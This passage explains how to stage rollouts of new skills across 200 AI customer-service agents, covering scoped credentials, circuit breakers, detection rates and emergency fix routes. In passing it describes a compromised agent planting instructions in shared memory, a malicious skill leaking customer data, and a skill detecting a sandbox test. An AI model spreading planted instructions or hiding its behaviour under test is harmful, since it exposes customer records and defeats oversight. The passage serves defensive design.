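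### Staged rollouts for a fleet of agents

The hypothetical company with 200 customer-service agents could send each new version of its order-lookup skill to groups of 5, 20, 75 and 100 agents in turn. Each group's credentials would open only the records of the customers assigned to that group. If an alarm stopped a malicious version in the first group, that version could have exposed the records of about 2.5% of customers.

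Technical controls must prevent the orchestrator from skipping these stages. If it holds a credential that can update all 200 agents, anyone who takes control of it can update them all at once. A separate conventional program could instead issue a short-lived credential for one group at a time, after the previous group's bake time has passed. AWS similarly avoids changing its own services in more than one "availability zone" (a separate part of a region) at the same time.

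The groups also need separate memories. Google warns that a bad canary can disrupt the control group, and this is more likely when agents exchange messages or share notes. An infected agent could write a malicious instruction into a shared memory, where the other 195 could read it without receiving the update. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI08* points out that corrupted memory can keep influencing an agent's plans after the source of the corruption is gone. A rollback therefore has to restore the agents' memories as well as the skill.

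For agents, it often makes sense to count tasks instead of systems in the detection formula. Suppose the malicious skill leaks data in one email out of 1,000, and each agent answers 40 emails a day. Five agents handle 200 emails a day, so the chance of seeing a leak on the first day is 18%, even if the monitoring catches every leak. A 95% chance requires about 3,000 emails, which would take five agents 15 days and 20 agents less than four. The company could replay old emails in a sandbox to reach that number sooner, although a malicious skill might detect the test.

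A circuit breaker is a fixed rule that stops an activity when a measurement passes a limit, without waiting for a person. One could halt the rollout as soon as any agent contacts an unapproved address. Another could cut off an agent's database access if the agent reads five times as many records as usual. Like hooks, circuit breakers must be out of reach of both the agents and the orchestrator.

The company also has to decide what happens after a circuit breaker trips. Zealynx's *OWASP ASI08 Explained* attributes cascades partly to systems that have no safe way to keep running with reduced functions. If Cloudflare's bot detection can't load any valid file, it now lets traffic through, because an outage would be worse. But an agent whose permission rules fail to load should stop, because it would otherwise run without those limits.

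Some companies already use staged rollouts as a safeguard for AI-written code. *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, by Dauginis and Chen, reports that more than 80% of service releases go through a canary at CloudKitchens, which runs kitchens for delivery restaurants. The navigation company Waze estimated that canaries can prevent a quarter of its incidents, Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis*. Both figures are for ordinary software releases, and neither measures how often a staged rollout would catch a malicious skill, prompt or model.

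### An emergency route for urgent fixes

Some security fixes can't wait four or five business days. Amazon shortens the bake times for an urgent change but keeps every stage. Very experienced engineers review the change and its urgency, and the team watches the deployment and limits other changes until it finishes.

Cloudflare's December outage shows why an urgent change still needs stages. The engineers were responding to a critical vulnerability and followed the approved procedure for switching off a rule, but nobody had ever used that procedure on this type of rule. Rolling back to a version that ran without trouble yesterday is usually safer than switching off a component that has always been on. A company could therefore send rollbacks to all groups quickly, but test new fixes and emergency switches on at least one group first.

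An agent should not be able to open the emergency route by itself, because an attacker could try to use that route too. For the 200 agents, the company might require two people to confirm the fix against a published advisory before running it on the first group for 15 minutes. The route's credential could expire after an hour. AWS recommends that emergency routes have time limits, extra monitoring, and controls at least as strict as those on the normal route.

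The emergency route must also work while other systems are down. During both Cloudflare outages, the company's own security systems kept some staff from the tools they needed. Cloudflare has since built backup access for 18 key services, and more than 200 employees practiced the emergency procedures on April 7, 2026.
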